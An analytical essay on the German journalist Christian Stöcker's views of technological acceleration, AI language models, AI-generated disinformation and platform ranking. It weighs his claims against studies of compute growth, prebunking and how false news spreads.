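# Christian Stöcker on AI risks and the power of technology companies

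## Who Stöcker is, and his argument about acceleration up to 2022

Christian Stöcker is a German cognitive psychologist and journalist who writes about artificial intelligence (AI), internet platforms and the companies behind them. He is professor of digital communication at HAW Hamburg, a university of applied sciences, and a columnist for the news magazine Der Spiegel. His 2020 book treats learning machines as one of several fast-moving technologies. He has since written about chatbots, disinformation, the owners of social networks and, in 2026, AI agents. Throughout this work, he argues that technology changes faster than people notice and faster than laws and institutions respond.

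The debate he takes part in uses a few technical terms. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write and answer questions. An AI agent is a language model given tools and permissions to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what people want, by means they would accept. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

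### Career

Stöcker grew up in Würzburg, studied psychology there and in Bristol, and completed a doctorate in cognitive psychology in 2003, according to reframe[Tech]'s *Christian Stöcker*, a short profile. He joined Spiegel Online in 2005 and took over its web, technology and media desk, "Netzwelt", in 2011. He moved to HAW Hamburg in 2016 and runs a master's programme there that teaches journalism to graduates of any subject, including shipping logistics and biochemistry.

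The column came out of that move. Stöcker told the story to the transport writer Katja Diehl in an interview shortly before the US election of November 2020, and the transcript was later published as She Drives Mobility's *SheDrivesMobility 44* (2024). His editors were somewhat annoyed at losing him and asked him to write a column at least. He had already written several pieces about misjudged risk, for instance about people who fear terrorists but not cancer, and "Der Rationalist" grew from these. He calls the result evidence-based opinion journalism, because he usually includes a link when he asserts something. He also thinks society needs people who translate new research for everyone else, and admits that it is vain of him to put it that way. He does not claim the expertise of the researchers he reports on, so a reader who wants to judge one of his columns has to judge the studies behind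 it.

### The book and its thesis

The Munich publisher Blessing published Stöcker's *Das Experiment sind wir* ("We Are the Experiment") in 2020. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education published its own edition in 2021, subtitled "basic knowledge for an accelerated world". The paperback publisher Pantheon then reissued the book as *Die Große Beschleunigung* ("The Great Acceleration"). Many people date the reissue to 2022, the year in its copyright line, but Stöcker signed the new preface in February 2023 and the publisher lists 24 May 2023 as the publication date. The chapters kept their titles and page numbers, but the opening chapter now gives the world's population as eight billion instead of seven and a half billion.

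In the preface and first chapter of *Das Experiment sind wir*, Stöcker (2020) observes that many technological, economic and ecological measurements have risen exponentially for decades. The International Geosphere-Biosphere Programme, a network of thousands of scientists, named this the Great Acceleration. Stöcker picks out seven "forces of change": digitalisation, machine learning, biotechnology, the climate crisis, the extinction of species, economic growth and population growth. He writes that humanity is the subject of the largest experiment in its history, with no control group. He asks whether billions of people who are bad at exponential functions can cope with a world that changes exponentially.

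A quantity grows exponentially when it is multiplied by the same factor in each equal period. Stöcker illustrates this with two walkers who each take thirty steps. The first takes ordinary steps, while each of the second walker's steps is twice as long as the one before. If the first step is one metre, the second walker covers 1,023 metres in ten steps, about 1,049 kilometres in twenty, and about 1.07 million kilometres in thirty. The full distance is nearly 27 times round the Earth (Stöcker rounds up to "almost 30"), and the last step is longer than all the others together.

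Growth can be exponential without doubling at every step. A quantity that grows at a fixed rate *r* in each period follows N(t) = N₀(1 + r)^t and doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + r) periods. At 2 per cent a year, roughly the average for the US economy over the twentieth century, the doubling time is 35 years. The rate stays the same, but the yearly addition grows with the total, from 50 million when the total is 2.5 billion to 100 million when it is 5 billion.

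Stöcker retells the legend of the inventor of chess, who asked a king for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and twice as many on each square after it. He writes that the number on the 64th square has 21 digits. It is 2^63, which has 19, and at about 25 milligrams a grain the rice on that square would weigh some 230 billion tonnes, not the "many trillions" in the book. The reissue repeats the slip. The slip does not weaken his argument, and may support it slightly by showing how hard such numbers are to handle.

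Stöcker gives several reasons why people are bad at this. In the interview with She Drives Mobility, he cites a three-question psychological test. In one question, water lilies double their area every day and cover a pond in a given number of days, and people have to say when half of it was covered. The right answer is one day before the pond is full, but the tempting answer is half the number of days. He says more than 44,000 people have taken the test and about half get this question wrong, in a predictable way. He adds that the other half get it right and that anyone can learn the principle. According to the book, people also get used to new things so quickly that smartphones seem to have been around for ever, idealise the past, and fall for hindsight bias, the feeling of having known all along. When asked months later what election result they had predicted, people remember a forecast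 closer to the actual result than the one they gave.

The institutional half of the argument is more about economics than psychology. In Stöcker's account, science and technology supply the exponential part, and markets supply the money and structures that bring it into daily life, often before regulators or anyone assessing the consequences can catch up. Stöcker (2023), in *Die Große Beschleunigung*, keeps the original's definition of what businesspeople call scaling, which is to build things with exponential potential, put a lot of money into them and see whether the curve really gets steeper. He told Diehl that politics still works in many respects as if it were the 1970s. His example was that German politicians kept talking about some tens of thousands of lignite jobs as if the whole system depended on them, while they let jobs in industries of the future disappear. He did not think this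 was inevitable. Manufacturers managed to build refrigerators without CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, once the danger was clear and governments acted.

The lily question is decent evidence that untrained intuition fails on a simple case of doubling, but much weaker evidence that institutions fail, since they employ people who can do the calculation. Stöcker's best evidence about institutions is the pandemic, when governments advised by epidemiologists still failed at first. But a government can understand exponential growth and still act late because acting is expensive or unpopular, and his coal example looks more like this than like a failure of arithmetic.

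### Learning machines: hopes and fears

Stöcker notes that Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, was nearing its physical limits in 2020. He thought machine learning would take over as a perhaps stronger driver of acceleration. In his second chapter, "Awakening Gods", he makes the case with the board game Go. In chess a player has on average about 35 possible moves, so looking three moves ahead means judging 42,875 positions. In Go the average is about 250, which gives more than 15 million positions. A computer can still check that many, but the number multiplies again with every further move. A Go board allows more legal positions than there are atoms in the known universe, so no program can work through every line of play to the end.

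AlphaGo, from the Google subsidiary DeepMind, combined an older search method with neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples. One network proposed promising moves and another estimated who was winning, so the search could ignore nearly everything else. DeepMind trained the system on games between humans, then had it play against itself. In a January 2016 paper, DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, in all five games. Before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players alive, over 70 per cent of some 400 voters on a German-language Go site still backed Lee. He lost four of the five games. Stöcker considers this a typical mistake, because people forecast from the status quo and "there is no status quo any more".

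The episode shows that experts misjudged how close machines were to beating a champion, but it doesn't necessarily show exponential progress. Beating a champion is a threshold, so a program that improves at a steady pace will also go from losing nearly every game to winning nearly every game within a short time, and spectators would be just as surprised.

Stöcker expected such machines mostly to improve science. Many problems in biotechnology and materials research involve searching an enormous number of candidates for the best solution, and learning machines are good at that. He told She Drives Mobility that by 2020 they had helped researchers find antibiotics that work against resistant hospital germs, and he predicted that better materials for solar cells would follow.

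Stöcker called the idea that an AI would wake up, seize power and exterminate humanity "total humbug". He did expect somebody to build a machine that no one could tell apart from a conscious being within a few decades, perhaps sooner, though he thought it unlikely that the machine would really be conscious. But his dismissal of the danger depended on people not being so stupid as to give such a machine access to markets, weapons systems or anything else it could do damage with. An AI agent is useful because somebody has given it access to things, so his reassurance from 2020 gets weaker as companies connect their models to more of the world.

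The dangers he took seriously were more immediate. A program trained on past hiring decisions will learn that chief executives are men and keep choosing men. He also describes search engines and video platforms that accidentally created habitats for right-wing extremists and Islamists, and mocks the young technology billionaires who blame the machine. On page 191, he writes that social networks use small signs of affection between friends to keep people on the service, for the operator's profit. His later work on platforms and disinformation grew from this idea. In the new preface, Stöcker directs readers to chapters eight to ten for the effects and dangers of learning machines, and recommends chapter two to anyone who wants to understand ChatGPT, which did not exist when he wrote the chapter.

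Stöcker argues that societies should stop treating each new state of affairs as the final one and plan for further change. They should also ask what is growing and what for, a phrase he takes from the economist Simon Kuznets. He thinks poor countries still need economic growth, but that it must stop driving up emissions. To that end he wants exponential growth of the right kind, such as that of the world's solar capacity, which grew tenfold between 2011 and 2017. The last chapter is therefore titled "Only the Exponential Function Can Save Us". He wants schools to look to the future too, and proposes that German lessons use science fiction in place of the classic coming-of-age novels. His 2020 advice on AI itself comes down to two warnings, one about what a machine may control and one about training it on unjust decisions, and he does not say in either who should enforce it.

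### Vollmers's review

Burkhard Vollmers, who reviewed the book in 2021 for *bwp@*, an online journal of vocational education, called it excellent and worth reading for people in many professions. He praised its polished, often entertaining style and, above all, its range. He noted that few books connect everyday errors of judgement with a study of trees in the Andes whose range moves 30 metres higher every year as the climate warms. He read it as a modern anthropology, an assessment of how humans relate to nature and to computers.

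His objections come from educational theory. Shaping the future deliberately requires some idea of it, and he doubts that anyone can know what digital technology will look like in twenty years. Hardly anyone before 2000 foresaw smartphones, social networks or the business model of the large internet companies. For school reading, he would choose Edward Snowden's autobiography before science fiction because of its moral dilemmas. He also objects that the phenomenological tradition in psychology, which studies what people intend and what things mean to them in everyday life, is missing. He argues that people learn and become politically active when an experience unsettles them, and that exponential functions do not move most people.

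The reviewer's point about foresight is only partly right. Stöcker himself says that the side effects of technology are hard to predict, and his new preface describes life in accelerated times as life with constant surprises. He asks people to expect change without claiming to know what it will be. But he also wants to steer the acceleration, which takes more foresight than preparing for it. On motivation, Stöcker and the reviewer are closer than the review suggests. Stöcker told Diehl that floods, droughts and forest fires would do more for climate policy than argument, because people judge things to be likely when they can easily remember them. He found this bitter. It is also a problem for his book, because the first remedy it offers is understanding.

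### Does a steep curve mean a fast-changing society?

Exponential growth need not be fast. *Die Exponentialgesellschaft* (Deutschmann 2025), a sociologist's study of more than eighty exponential trends, opens with the same motto as Stöcker's first chapter, the physicist Al Bartlett's remark that humanity's greatest weakness is its failure to understand the exponential function. Deutschmann shares Stöcker's alarm but calls it an error to equate exponential with rapid, since growth of 0.1 per cent a year is also exponential. In his example, a stalagmite one millimetre high that grows by 0.1 millimetres a year reaches about a metre after 10,000 years. If it grows by 0.1 per cent a year instead, it lags behind for a long time but reaches 22 metres by the end of the same period; at 0.2 per cent it would reach 476 kilometres. Knowing that growth is exponential is therefore of little use for predicting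 the next decade unless the rate is also known. Stöcker explains the percentages correctly, but his shorthand in the new preface, "ever faster", makes it easy to confuse exponential with rapid.

Exponential growth in a quantity does not necessarily produce exponential growth in its effects, and the best example is in Stöcker's own first chapter. He writes that carbon dioxide emissions rise exponentially while the average global temperature rises only linearly, because each additional amount of the gas warms the planet less than the one before. More generally, if an effect depends on the logarithm of a quantity that grows as e^(rt), the effect grows linearly, as *rt*. Stöcker rightly adds that this is no reason to relax, since linear warming can still ruin harvests and flood coasts.

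Several of his seven forces had also stopped growing exponentially by the time he wrote. The world's population took 37 years to double from 2.5 to 5 billion, but will probably need more than 63 for the next doubling. Growth in the US and other rich economies has slowed since about 2000. Stöcker reports all this himself, which makes the book more careful than its slogan.

His better evidence is how quickly people adopted new products. He writes that cars needed almost 75 years from their launch as a consumer product to reach about 90 per cent of households, whereas smartphones became ubiquitous less than ten years after the first iPhone of 2007. The two measures differ, since one is household ownership and the other is visibility in public, and smartphones could use existing mobile networks. Still, this tells us more about social change than his comparison of a phone with the computers of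 Apollo 11, because the phone is tens of thousands of times more powerful but people's lives have not changed by that factor.

Society does not change as fast as its technology, and Stöcker's argument depends on this, because he is warning about the gap between them. He told She Drives Mobility that societies and politics do not change at an exponential pace, and called this a central problem. On this reading, his thesis has to be shown case by case, by comparing how quickly a technology spreads with how quickly a rule or habit follows. For AI, this means asking who uses a system, and for what, before drawing conclusions from growth figures such as those he cited for AI training in 2023.

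## 2023: His response to ChatGPT

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and Stöcker published three columns the following spring. *Technologischer Fortschritt* (2023), subtitled "the return of belief in miracles", appeared on 1 April. *Machtkampf der KI* (2023), "a tsunami is rolling towards us", followed on 7 May, and *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), "the fear of the monster behind the mask", on 4 June. HAW Hamburg's repository lists all three without their text. The titles and dates are not enough to reconstruct his arguments or to establish what he thought in June of the warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. In a short blog post also titled *Künstliche Intelligenz*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) noted that the May column quoted him in German translation.

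Two other sources give Stöcker's arguments from that year in detail. TU Dresden's *Rasantes Wachstum, rasanter Wandel* (2023) summarises a public lecture on AI and the future of public debate that he gave in Dresden on 12 June. His chapter *Lernende Maschinen und die Zukunft der Öffentlichkeit* (Stöcker, 2024) makes many of the same points, with references. It was published in the conference volume *Tagungsband KI Text*, and he was still checking sources for it in October 2023.

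### Computing power and model size

The lecture used exponential curves throughout. The first showed Moore's law, and the second showed the computing power that developers used to train AI systems. According to TU Dresden, this computing power rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2019. That is about 18.2 doublings, or one every 4.6 months. Doubling every two years would have produced an 11-fold rise.

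The figure comes from OpenAI, but the end date is wrong. OpenAI's *AI and compute* appeared on 16 May 2018, so it cannot cover 2019. Its chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, runs from a 2012 image-recognition network to a 2017 successor of AlphaGo. At OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months, 18.2 doublings take just over five years, so the lecture's dates make the growth look slower than OpenAI found. If the 3.4-month pace had held for seven years, the increase would have been about 27-million-fold.

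OpenAI also changed its comparison with Moore's law. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes the original version, which assumed a doubling every 18 months and gave a 12-fold increase. The later version assumes a doubling every two years and gives a 7-fold increase, but both figures are far below the growth in training compute.

Stöcker also used these data to make a point about power, noting that companies such as Google drove the growth while universities and non-profit organisations hardly took part. OpenAI's numbers help explain why. If ordinary progress in chips accounts for a factor of seven, a factor of roughly 43,000 remains. Developers achieved this by using more chips, choosing more suitable ones and training for longer, and most of that costs money. University budgets do not double every few months, and company budgets cannot do so for long,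 so the pace in the chart was bound to slow down.

The chart also covers only well-known results that used a lot of computing power for their time, so it describes the largest projects, not AI research in general. Computing power is an input to a system, and OpenAI named data and better algorithms as the other two sources of progress. It also remarked that massive computing power sometimes only exposes the shortcomings of current algorithms.

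The third curve showed the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a network learns in training. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion and GPT-3 had 175 billion, a 117-fold increase, and Stöcker expected later models to reach the trillions. But two models are not enough to establish an exponential trend, and size turned out to be a poor guide to ability. In November 2026, Willison posted about a model with 27 billion parameters that ran on his laptop and could interpret the learned values inside a network, which GPT-3 could not do despite being more than six times as large.

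### Does a language model only predict the next word?

Stöcker then spent twenty minutes explaining how neural networks work, knowledge he called part of the toolkit of an enlightened person in 2023. He explained that volunteers in the US had written the digits 0 to 9 in boxes so that networks could learn to read handwriting from these examples, and why image software had hallucinated fantasy animals into a blue sky. His main conclusion was that AI does not know any meaning and certainly has no consciousness. He said a text generator simply looks at which word is most likely to follow another.

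As a description of the basic operation, this is nearly right. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. The probability of a whole text is then a product:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on all the preceding text, which can be many pages, whereas Stöcker's wording suggests a table of which word follows which. Such a table could not answer a question, because it would take only the last word into account. Programs also often choose at random among the likely tokens, so the most probable one does not always appear. After the first stage of training, developers train a model further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass a test, so its probabilities no longer simply reflect what people tend to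 write.

Stöcker's account is much less useful for working out what a model cannot do. A program that can correctly continue "48,317 × 90,562 =", or the same problem with any other such pair of numbers, has to calculate in some way, because most of these products appear nowhere in its training text. In 2026, language models complete long programming jobs and write mathematical proofs that proof-checking software accepts. They still produce the proofs token by token, as Stöcker described, but anyone who knew only his description would have expected plausible-looking proofs with mistakes.

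Whether a model grasps meaning is a harder question. Kathrin Burghardt, who also contributed to *Tagungsband KI Text*, cites the philosopher Eva Weber-Guskar, who argued that language models do not look at the world to find out what is true, but produce texts on the basis of other texts. This is a better argument than the one from prediction, because it rests on something the program lacks. It applied well to the ChatGPT of early 2023, but applies less well to an AI agent, which can look something up or run a test and read the result before it answers. Neither the prediction of words nor success at difficult tasks settles whether a model is conscious. Stöcker may well be right to deny that it is, but he needs a theory of consciousness to support the denial.

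His practical advice holds up better. TU Dresden's announcement of the lecture, *KI und die Zukunft der Öffentlichkeit* (2023), warned that people never know where AI systems get their knowledge or whether it is reliable. Stöcker's chapter gives an example from journalism. By April 2023 the German newspaper publisher Ippen Media had published several hundred articles written with some help from AI. One of them contained a substantial error, which Ippen corrected only after a journalist from another newsroom pointed it out. The correction did not mention that AI had written the text. Ippen's digital editor-in-chief, Markus Knall, blamed the editorial checks, not the technology.

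### The expected surge in fakes

Ippen's error was an accident, but in Dresden Stöcker was more worried about disinformation, which is false information spread knowingly. He showed the audience how fast image generators were improving. He had asked Dall-E and Midjourney for a robot explaining exponential growth to students, and within a few months the results went from crude to almost photographic. The curve on the blackboard was wrong every time. "Perhaps that is quite reassuring", he said. But it should not reassure anyone for long, because a mistake that viewers can spot in one version may be gone from the next.

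He predicted that very convincing disinformation would increase explosively and would soon include realistic video as well as images and text. In his best-known example, from 22 May 2023, three weeks before the lecture, an anonymous Twitter account named like a local television station posted a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon. The Russian state broadcaster RT shared it and later deleted its post. The picture caused the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, to dip by about 0.3 per cent before recovering. This was far less than the collapse in share prices that fakes can cause according to TU Dresden's summary.

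Other cases in Stöcker's chapter come from election campaigns. Shortly before Chicago's mayoral election, a fake recording circulated in which the candidate Paul Vallas seemed to say that police officers used to shoot dozens of suspects and nobody cared. Fake recordings of candidates also circulated before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023. Some fakes were much cruder. The US organisation NewsGuard found almost fifty websites full of machine-written "news", partly because the texts contained phrases such as "as an AI language model". An article announcing President Biden's death included the chatbot's message refusing to write it.

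These cases show that people were willing and able to make such fakes in 2023. They provide little evidence of how many people believed the fakes, and Stöcker concedes that the effect of disinformation on votes often remains unclear. The political scientist Andreas Jungherr raises a related objection in the University of Bamberg's *Interview on Artificial Intelligence and ChatGPT*. He argues that the impact of disinformation depends on many factors, not only on how difficult it is to make. People have limited attention, so ten times as many fakes will not get ten times as many views. Stöcker would reply that social networks already favour false and emotional content, so fakes that are easy to make can also reach an audience easily. The elections of the following years were a better test of his forecast than anything available in June 2023.

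### New rules and provenance labels

In Dresden, Stöcker called on lawmakers to very quickly renegotiate and regulate personality rights, the right to one's own image and copyright. He also said society should prepare the public for AI at high speed, which he called prebunking, instead of trying to stop it.

A stronger right to one's own image would cover only some of his own examples. It would have helped Donald Trump against a video by Ron DeSantis's campaign, which used AI-generated pictures of Trump embracing the epidemiologist Anthony Fauci. It would not have applied to the Pentagon picture, because that shows a building. Enforcement would also be difficult. The makers of "Wolf News", a fictitious channel whose artificial presenters put forward pro-Chinese positions, probably used software from the British company Synthesia, even though its terms already prohibited political content.

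In the chapter, Stöcker looks for more technical defences. He starts from a paper by Josh Goldstein and colleagues, published in January 2023 after a workshop with OpenAI, which lists fourteen measures against automated propaganda. Five of them rely on the companies that develop the models, for instance to make machine-written text easier to detect or to tighten the terms of use. Two months later, someone put Meta's language model Llama on a file-sharing network, including the parameters it had learned in training, so anyone could run it without Meta's permission. Stöcker concludes that central control over large language models, of whatever kind, is "no longer realistic".

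This argument is convincing for propaganda, because a leaked model stays available permanently and even an old one can write a false news item. But the conclusion is too broad. Llama's leak did not give anyone the means to train the next, more capable model, and Stöcker's own curve shows that only a few wealthy companies had those means. Governments can still supervise those companies, even if they cannot recall a leaked model.

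He has doubts about most of the other measures as well:

- Governments could restrict access to chips or training data, but states are themselves often behind disinformation.
- Developers could plant detectable traces in training data, though Goldstein and colleagues thought that propagandists could probably get round them.
- Platforms and AI companies could work together. Stöcker would welcome this, but their voluntary efforts against hate speech had produced mixed results.
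- Users could prove that they are real people, for example with the eye scans of the start-up Worldcoin. He doubts that the public would accept this from a private company.

He is more hopeful about provenance labels. Under a standard called C2PA, a camera can attach an encrypted record to a photograph that gives the date, the place and, if desired, the photographer. Platforms could then mark such pictures as more reliable. Honest photographers would identify their own work, so nobody would have to detect every fake. But many genuine pictures will lack a label, and a photograph of a staged scene can carry an accurate record of when and where it was taken.

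### Does prebunking work?

Media literacy is the measure Stöcker considers both necessary and immediately possible. He argues that a society without a shared basis of facts cannot make sensible democratic decisions.

Experiments on prebunking test something narrower than his programme. Typically, people watch a short film or play a game that explains a manipulation technique, such as scapegoating or a false choice between two options, and then judge examples. In 2022, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues reported a trial of short films shown as YouTube advertisements. Viewers who answered a question within a day were on average about 5 per cent better at recognising the techniques. The gain is small, but advertisements can reach millions of people cheaply.

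The games have a more serious problem. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier experiments in 2023 and found that players had mostly become more inclined to call any news item false, even a true one, and had not become better at telling true items from false ones. For Stöcker's purposes this would be a failure, since people who doubt everything do not share a basis of facts either. Both studies dealt with manipulative messages and news items, not with photorealistic AI images. His robot pictures suggest that lessons about visual mistakes would soon be out of date. Teaching people to check who published a picture should stay useful for longer.

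### The alternative of a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called for laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. An essay in the German monthly Blätter described it as notable that the letter came from AI experts and not from the humanities. The essay also linked the letter to the old fear that humans might be enslaved by their own creation.

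In *ChatGPT auf dem Weg zur Weltherrschaft*, Budrich and Esser (2023) criticised that year's AI debate for attributing human traits to computing power, mostly bad ones such as a hunger for power. Stöcker's twenty minutes on neural networks were a good remedy for this habit, but they do not answer the letter, because a program can do damage without wanting anything.

The letter and the lecture mostly address different dangers. People made the Pentagon picture and the Chicago recording with tools that already existed, so a pause in training larger models would not have prevented either. At OpenAI's old doubling time of 3.4 months, computing power would grow by a factor of about 3.4 in six months, a little under two doublings. A six-month pause would therefore have given lawmakers some time, which Stöcker also thought they needed. The letter also included some of his demands, such as provenance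 systems and new rules.

Competition is a stronger argument against a pause than the Llama leak. No laboratory wanted to stop while its rivals carried on, and the pause never happened. Stöcker's approach had the advantage that schools, newsrooms and governments could start without the companies' agreement. But prebunking only protects people from believing something false, so it doesn't help against a system that can do harm without persuading anyone.

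## 2024 and 2025: Platforms, their owners and disinformation

In his 2023 lecture, Stöcker worried most about how easy it had become to make convincing fakes. By 2024 he was talking more about how fakes reach people, which depends on a few companies' ranking software and on what their owners want. His most detailed account is *Information und Desinformation* (June 2024), a podcast interview with ZEVEDI, a German research centre on digitalisation.

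### Three kinds of misleading information

Stöcker avoids the term "fake news". He thinks Donald Trump made it useless by applying it to whatever he disliked, and when Stöcker's research project surveyed experts, they all wanted people to stop using it. He prefers a classification that the researcher Claire Wardle proposed in 2017. It divides falsehoods into disinformation, which people spread knowingly, and misinformation, which they spread believing it is true. A third category, malinformation, may be entirely accurate but is presented in a way that distorts the picture. Stöcker's example is a person who talks about the very rare cases of harm from a vaccine but never about the harm the disease would do without it. He uses the word more broadly than Wardle, whose own examples included leaks and harassment.

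Stöcker suspects that misinformation is a bigger problem than disinformation, because people who pass on a lie in good faith give it most of its reach. During the 2017 G20 summit in Hamburg, a WhatsApp voice message circulated in which a woman, apparently a police officer, said the emergency department of St. Georg hospital had been attacked. Some Hamburg newspapers reported the attack as fact. Stöcker's journalism students rang the hospital and learned there had been none. The newspapers had spread misinformation, whatever the woman intended.

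### Disinformation from politicians and the press

Stöcker told ZEVEDI that disinformation from supposedly serious media might be at least as big a problem as disinformation on the internet. His example was the "coal winter", a phrase that conservative members of parliament and the tabloid Bild used to argue that Germany had made a terrible mistake by closing its last three nuclear power stations. But in the winter of 2023/24 Germany generated the least electricity from coal since 1959, according to figures that Bruno Burger of the Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems compiled, partly from East German paper records. Stöcker called the phrase clear and deliberate disinformation. He had just written what he described as an angry book about disinformation on fossil fuels, *Männer, die die Welt verbrennen* ("Men Who Burn the World", 2024).

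Burger's figures show that there was no coal winter, but not that closing the reactors was right, since Germany might have burned even less coal with them running. On Wardle's definition, the phrase "coal winter" was disinformation only if the people who used it knew it was false. Stöcker gives good evidence that it was false but assumes that they knew.

He also described many small outlets that imitate journalism. The best funded is Nius, financed by Frank Gotthard, a member of the conservative CDU. According to Stöcker, Nius falsely claimed that pictures of demonstrations against the AfD, Germany's main far-right party, were doctored to make the crowds look bigger. On the messaging service Telegram, some channels have 100,000 to 150,000 followers and mix conspiracy theories with advertisements for survival equipment. One promoted a settlement on a Canadian island where followers could escape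 the end of the world. Stöcker's staff reported channels that used a swastika as their logo, which is illegal in Germany, but nothing happened.

Stöcker sees Russian influence in part of this scene. He says the Nazi slogan "Lügenpresse" ("lying press") returned at German "peace vigils" in 2014, after Russia had moved into Crimea and about eight months before the anti-Islam movement Pegida took it up. The timing fits his view that the slogan served Russian propaganda, but does not establish who revived it. He concedes that such outlets remain a niche and that most Germans get their news elsewhere.

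### From news judgement to engagement ranking

Journalism researchers have long lists of "news factors", the criteria editors use to decide what matters. These include an event's importance, how many people it affects, how close it is and whether anyone famous is involved. A train derailment in Bavaria interests Germans more than one in India, unless a German film star is on the Indian train. Bild weighs these factors differently from the Frankfurter Allgemeine, but both are supposed to report things that really happened.

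Search engines and social networks have determined much of what people see for fifteen or twenty years, and they use other criteria. Social networks mainly use engagement ranking, which orders posts by the reactions, comments, shares or viewing time they are likely to draw. Stöcker argues that people react especially strongly to things that make them angry. The ranking software learns this from their behaviour and moves such posts up. Journalists have to stick to the facts, while liars can invent whatever will anger the most people, so lies have an advantage even though nobody programmed the software to favour them.

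He says the details differ between companies:

- Facebook's software ranks by shares, comments, likes and other emoji reactions, not by clicks. Stöcker thinks this made Trump an ideal politician for social media, because he produced outrage around the clock.
- YouTube's software aims for viewing time, and counts the videos people watch afterwards as well as the current one.
- TikTok tests each video on a small audience. About ten accounts see it first, and if enough of them watch it again or react, it goes to 100 and then to 1,000. At that rate a video needs only five more steps to get from ten viewers to a million, so even somebody's first video can become a hit.

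A search engine can go wrong in a similar way. If people click on a link and don't return to the results for a long time, the software counts it as a good result. Holocaust deniers spend a long time on pages that deny the Holocaust, so Google's software learned to put those pages near the top. Stöcker repeatedly wrote to Google's European press spokesman about these pages, and says the company took a very long time to fix the problem.

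His contrast with the past is a bit too simple, because tabloids sold outrage long before Facebook did, and the coal winter came from a newspaper and members of parliament. During the 2020 US election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. On Facebook, these users saw less uncivil content, as Stöcker would expect. But on both platforms, users with the chronological feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes did not measurably change. Companies can program their software to consider more than engagement, and Facebook's ranking apparently limited the reach of some unreliable sources.

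### Does false news spread better than true news?

Stöcker relies on a well-known paper in *Science* for his claim that lies have an advantage. In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), Vosoughi, Roy and Aral studied about 126,000 "cascades" of news stories that spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. A cascade is a tweet and the unbroken chain of retweets that starts from it. About 3 million people had tweeted the stories more than 4.5 million times, and six fact-checking organisations had judged whether they were true.

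True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 per cent of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False stories were 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted, even after the researchers allowed for the age, activity and followers of the account that posted them. The users who spread false news had fewer followers on average, and automated accounts sped up true and false news about equally, so neither audience size nor automation explained the difference. Because fact-checkers might pick unusual stories, three students checked a second sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had examined, and the pattern was nearly identical.

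Stöcker told ZEVEDI that disinformation spreads faster, more broadly and more deeply than facts. Vosoughi and colleagues reported this pattern for false news on Twitter, but they expressly made no claim about intentions, so their false news includes honest mistakes. They also studied what people chose to retweet, not how software ranked posts. Twitter showed posts mostly in chronological order until 2016, so for most of the period they studied, false news spread more than true news without much help from engagement ranking. A company that rewards sharing may well increase this advantage, but the researchers did not test this.

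It also only partly supports the idea that anger drives sharing. The researchers compared stories with the tweets that users had seen in the previous 60 days and found that the false stories were more novel. Replies to false stories expressed more surprise and disgust. The researchers also measured anger but did not report a difference in it. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* (2021) similarly describes false rumours as containing more words of disgust, fear and surprise. Stöcker's mechanism would work just as well with these emotions, because a liar can invent surprising stories as easily as scandalous ones.

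Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the same data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021). Large cascades tend to be deeper and broader than small ones, whatever they are about, so they compared true and false cascades of the same size. The differences in shape almost entirely disappeared. If a true story and a false one had both reached 100 people, nobody could tell from how they spread which was which, according to Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021). People were still more likely to pass on the false story.

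A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose each person who shares a story gets R others to share it on average, where R is less than 1. The expected number of sharers is then

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

If R is 0.5, the average cascade has two sharers. If R is 0.85, or 70 per cent higher, the average cascade has between six and seven. These illustrative values show how a moderate difference in people's willingness to share can produce a large difference in reach.

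The reanalysis therefore leaves intact Stöcker's main point that false information "scales" better, but "faster, broader and deeper" are mostly three consequences of one difference. The figures on depth are also less certain than those on size, because platforms do not record from whom each user picked up a post and researchers have to infer the chains of sharing. According to *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024), nobody can check these reconstructions against the real chains, and they change which users look influential.

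The result also affects which countermeasures make sense. Ugander told Stanford News that demoting accounts with many followers, or flagging stories that have passed through long chains, would slow true news as much as false. He preferred prompting people to think about accuracy before they share, and teaching digital literacy better. Stöcker also puts education first, though he told ZEVEDI that Germany's federal school system makes it "hellishly hard" to get new material into lessons. Schools also cannot reach the users of the Telegram groups, who he says are mostly over 50.

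Stöcker is more pessimistic about corrections, which he says never get as much reach as the original lie. This is probably true of corrections published as separate articles, but less so of those that appear on the post itself. On X, users can write "community notes", which X attaches to a post once enough people with different views have rated them helpful. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* compares posts that received a note with a weighted combination of similar posts that did not, and reports sizable reductions in engagement. A note can only affect what happens after it appears, so a lie that spreads within an hour will still do most of its damage.

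### Game footage and AI fakes

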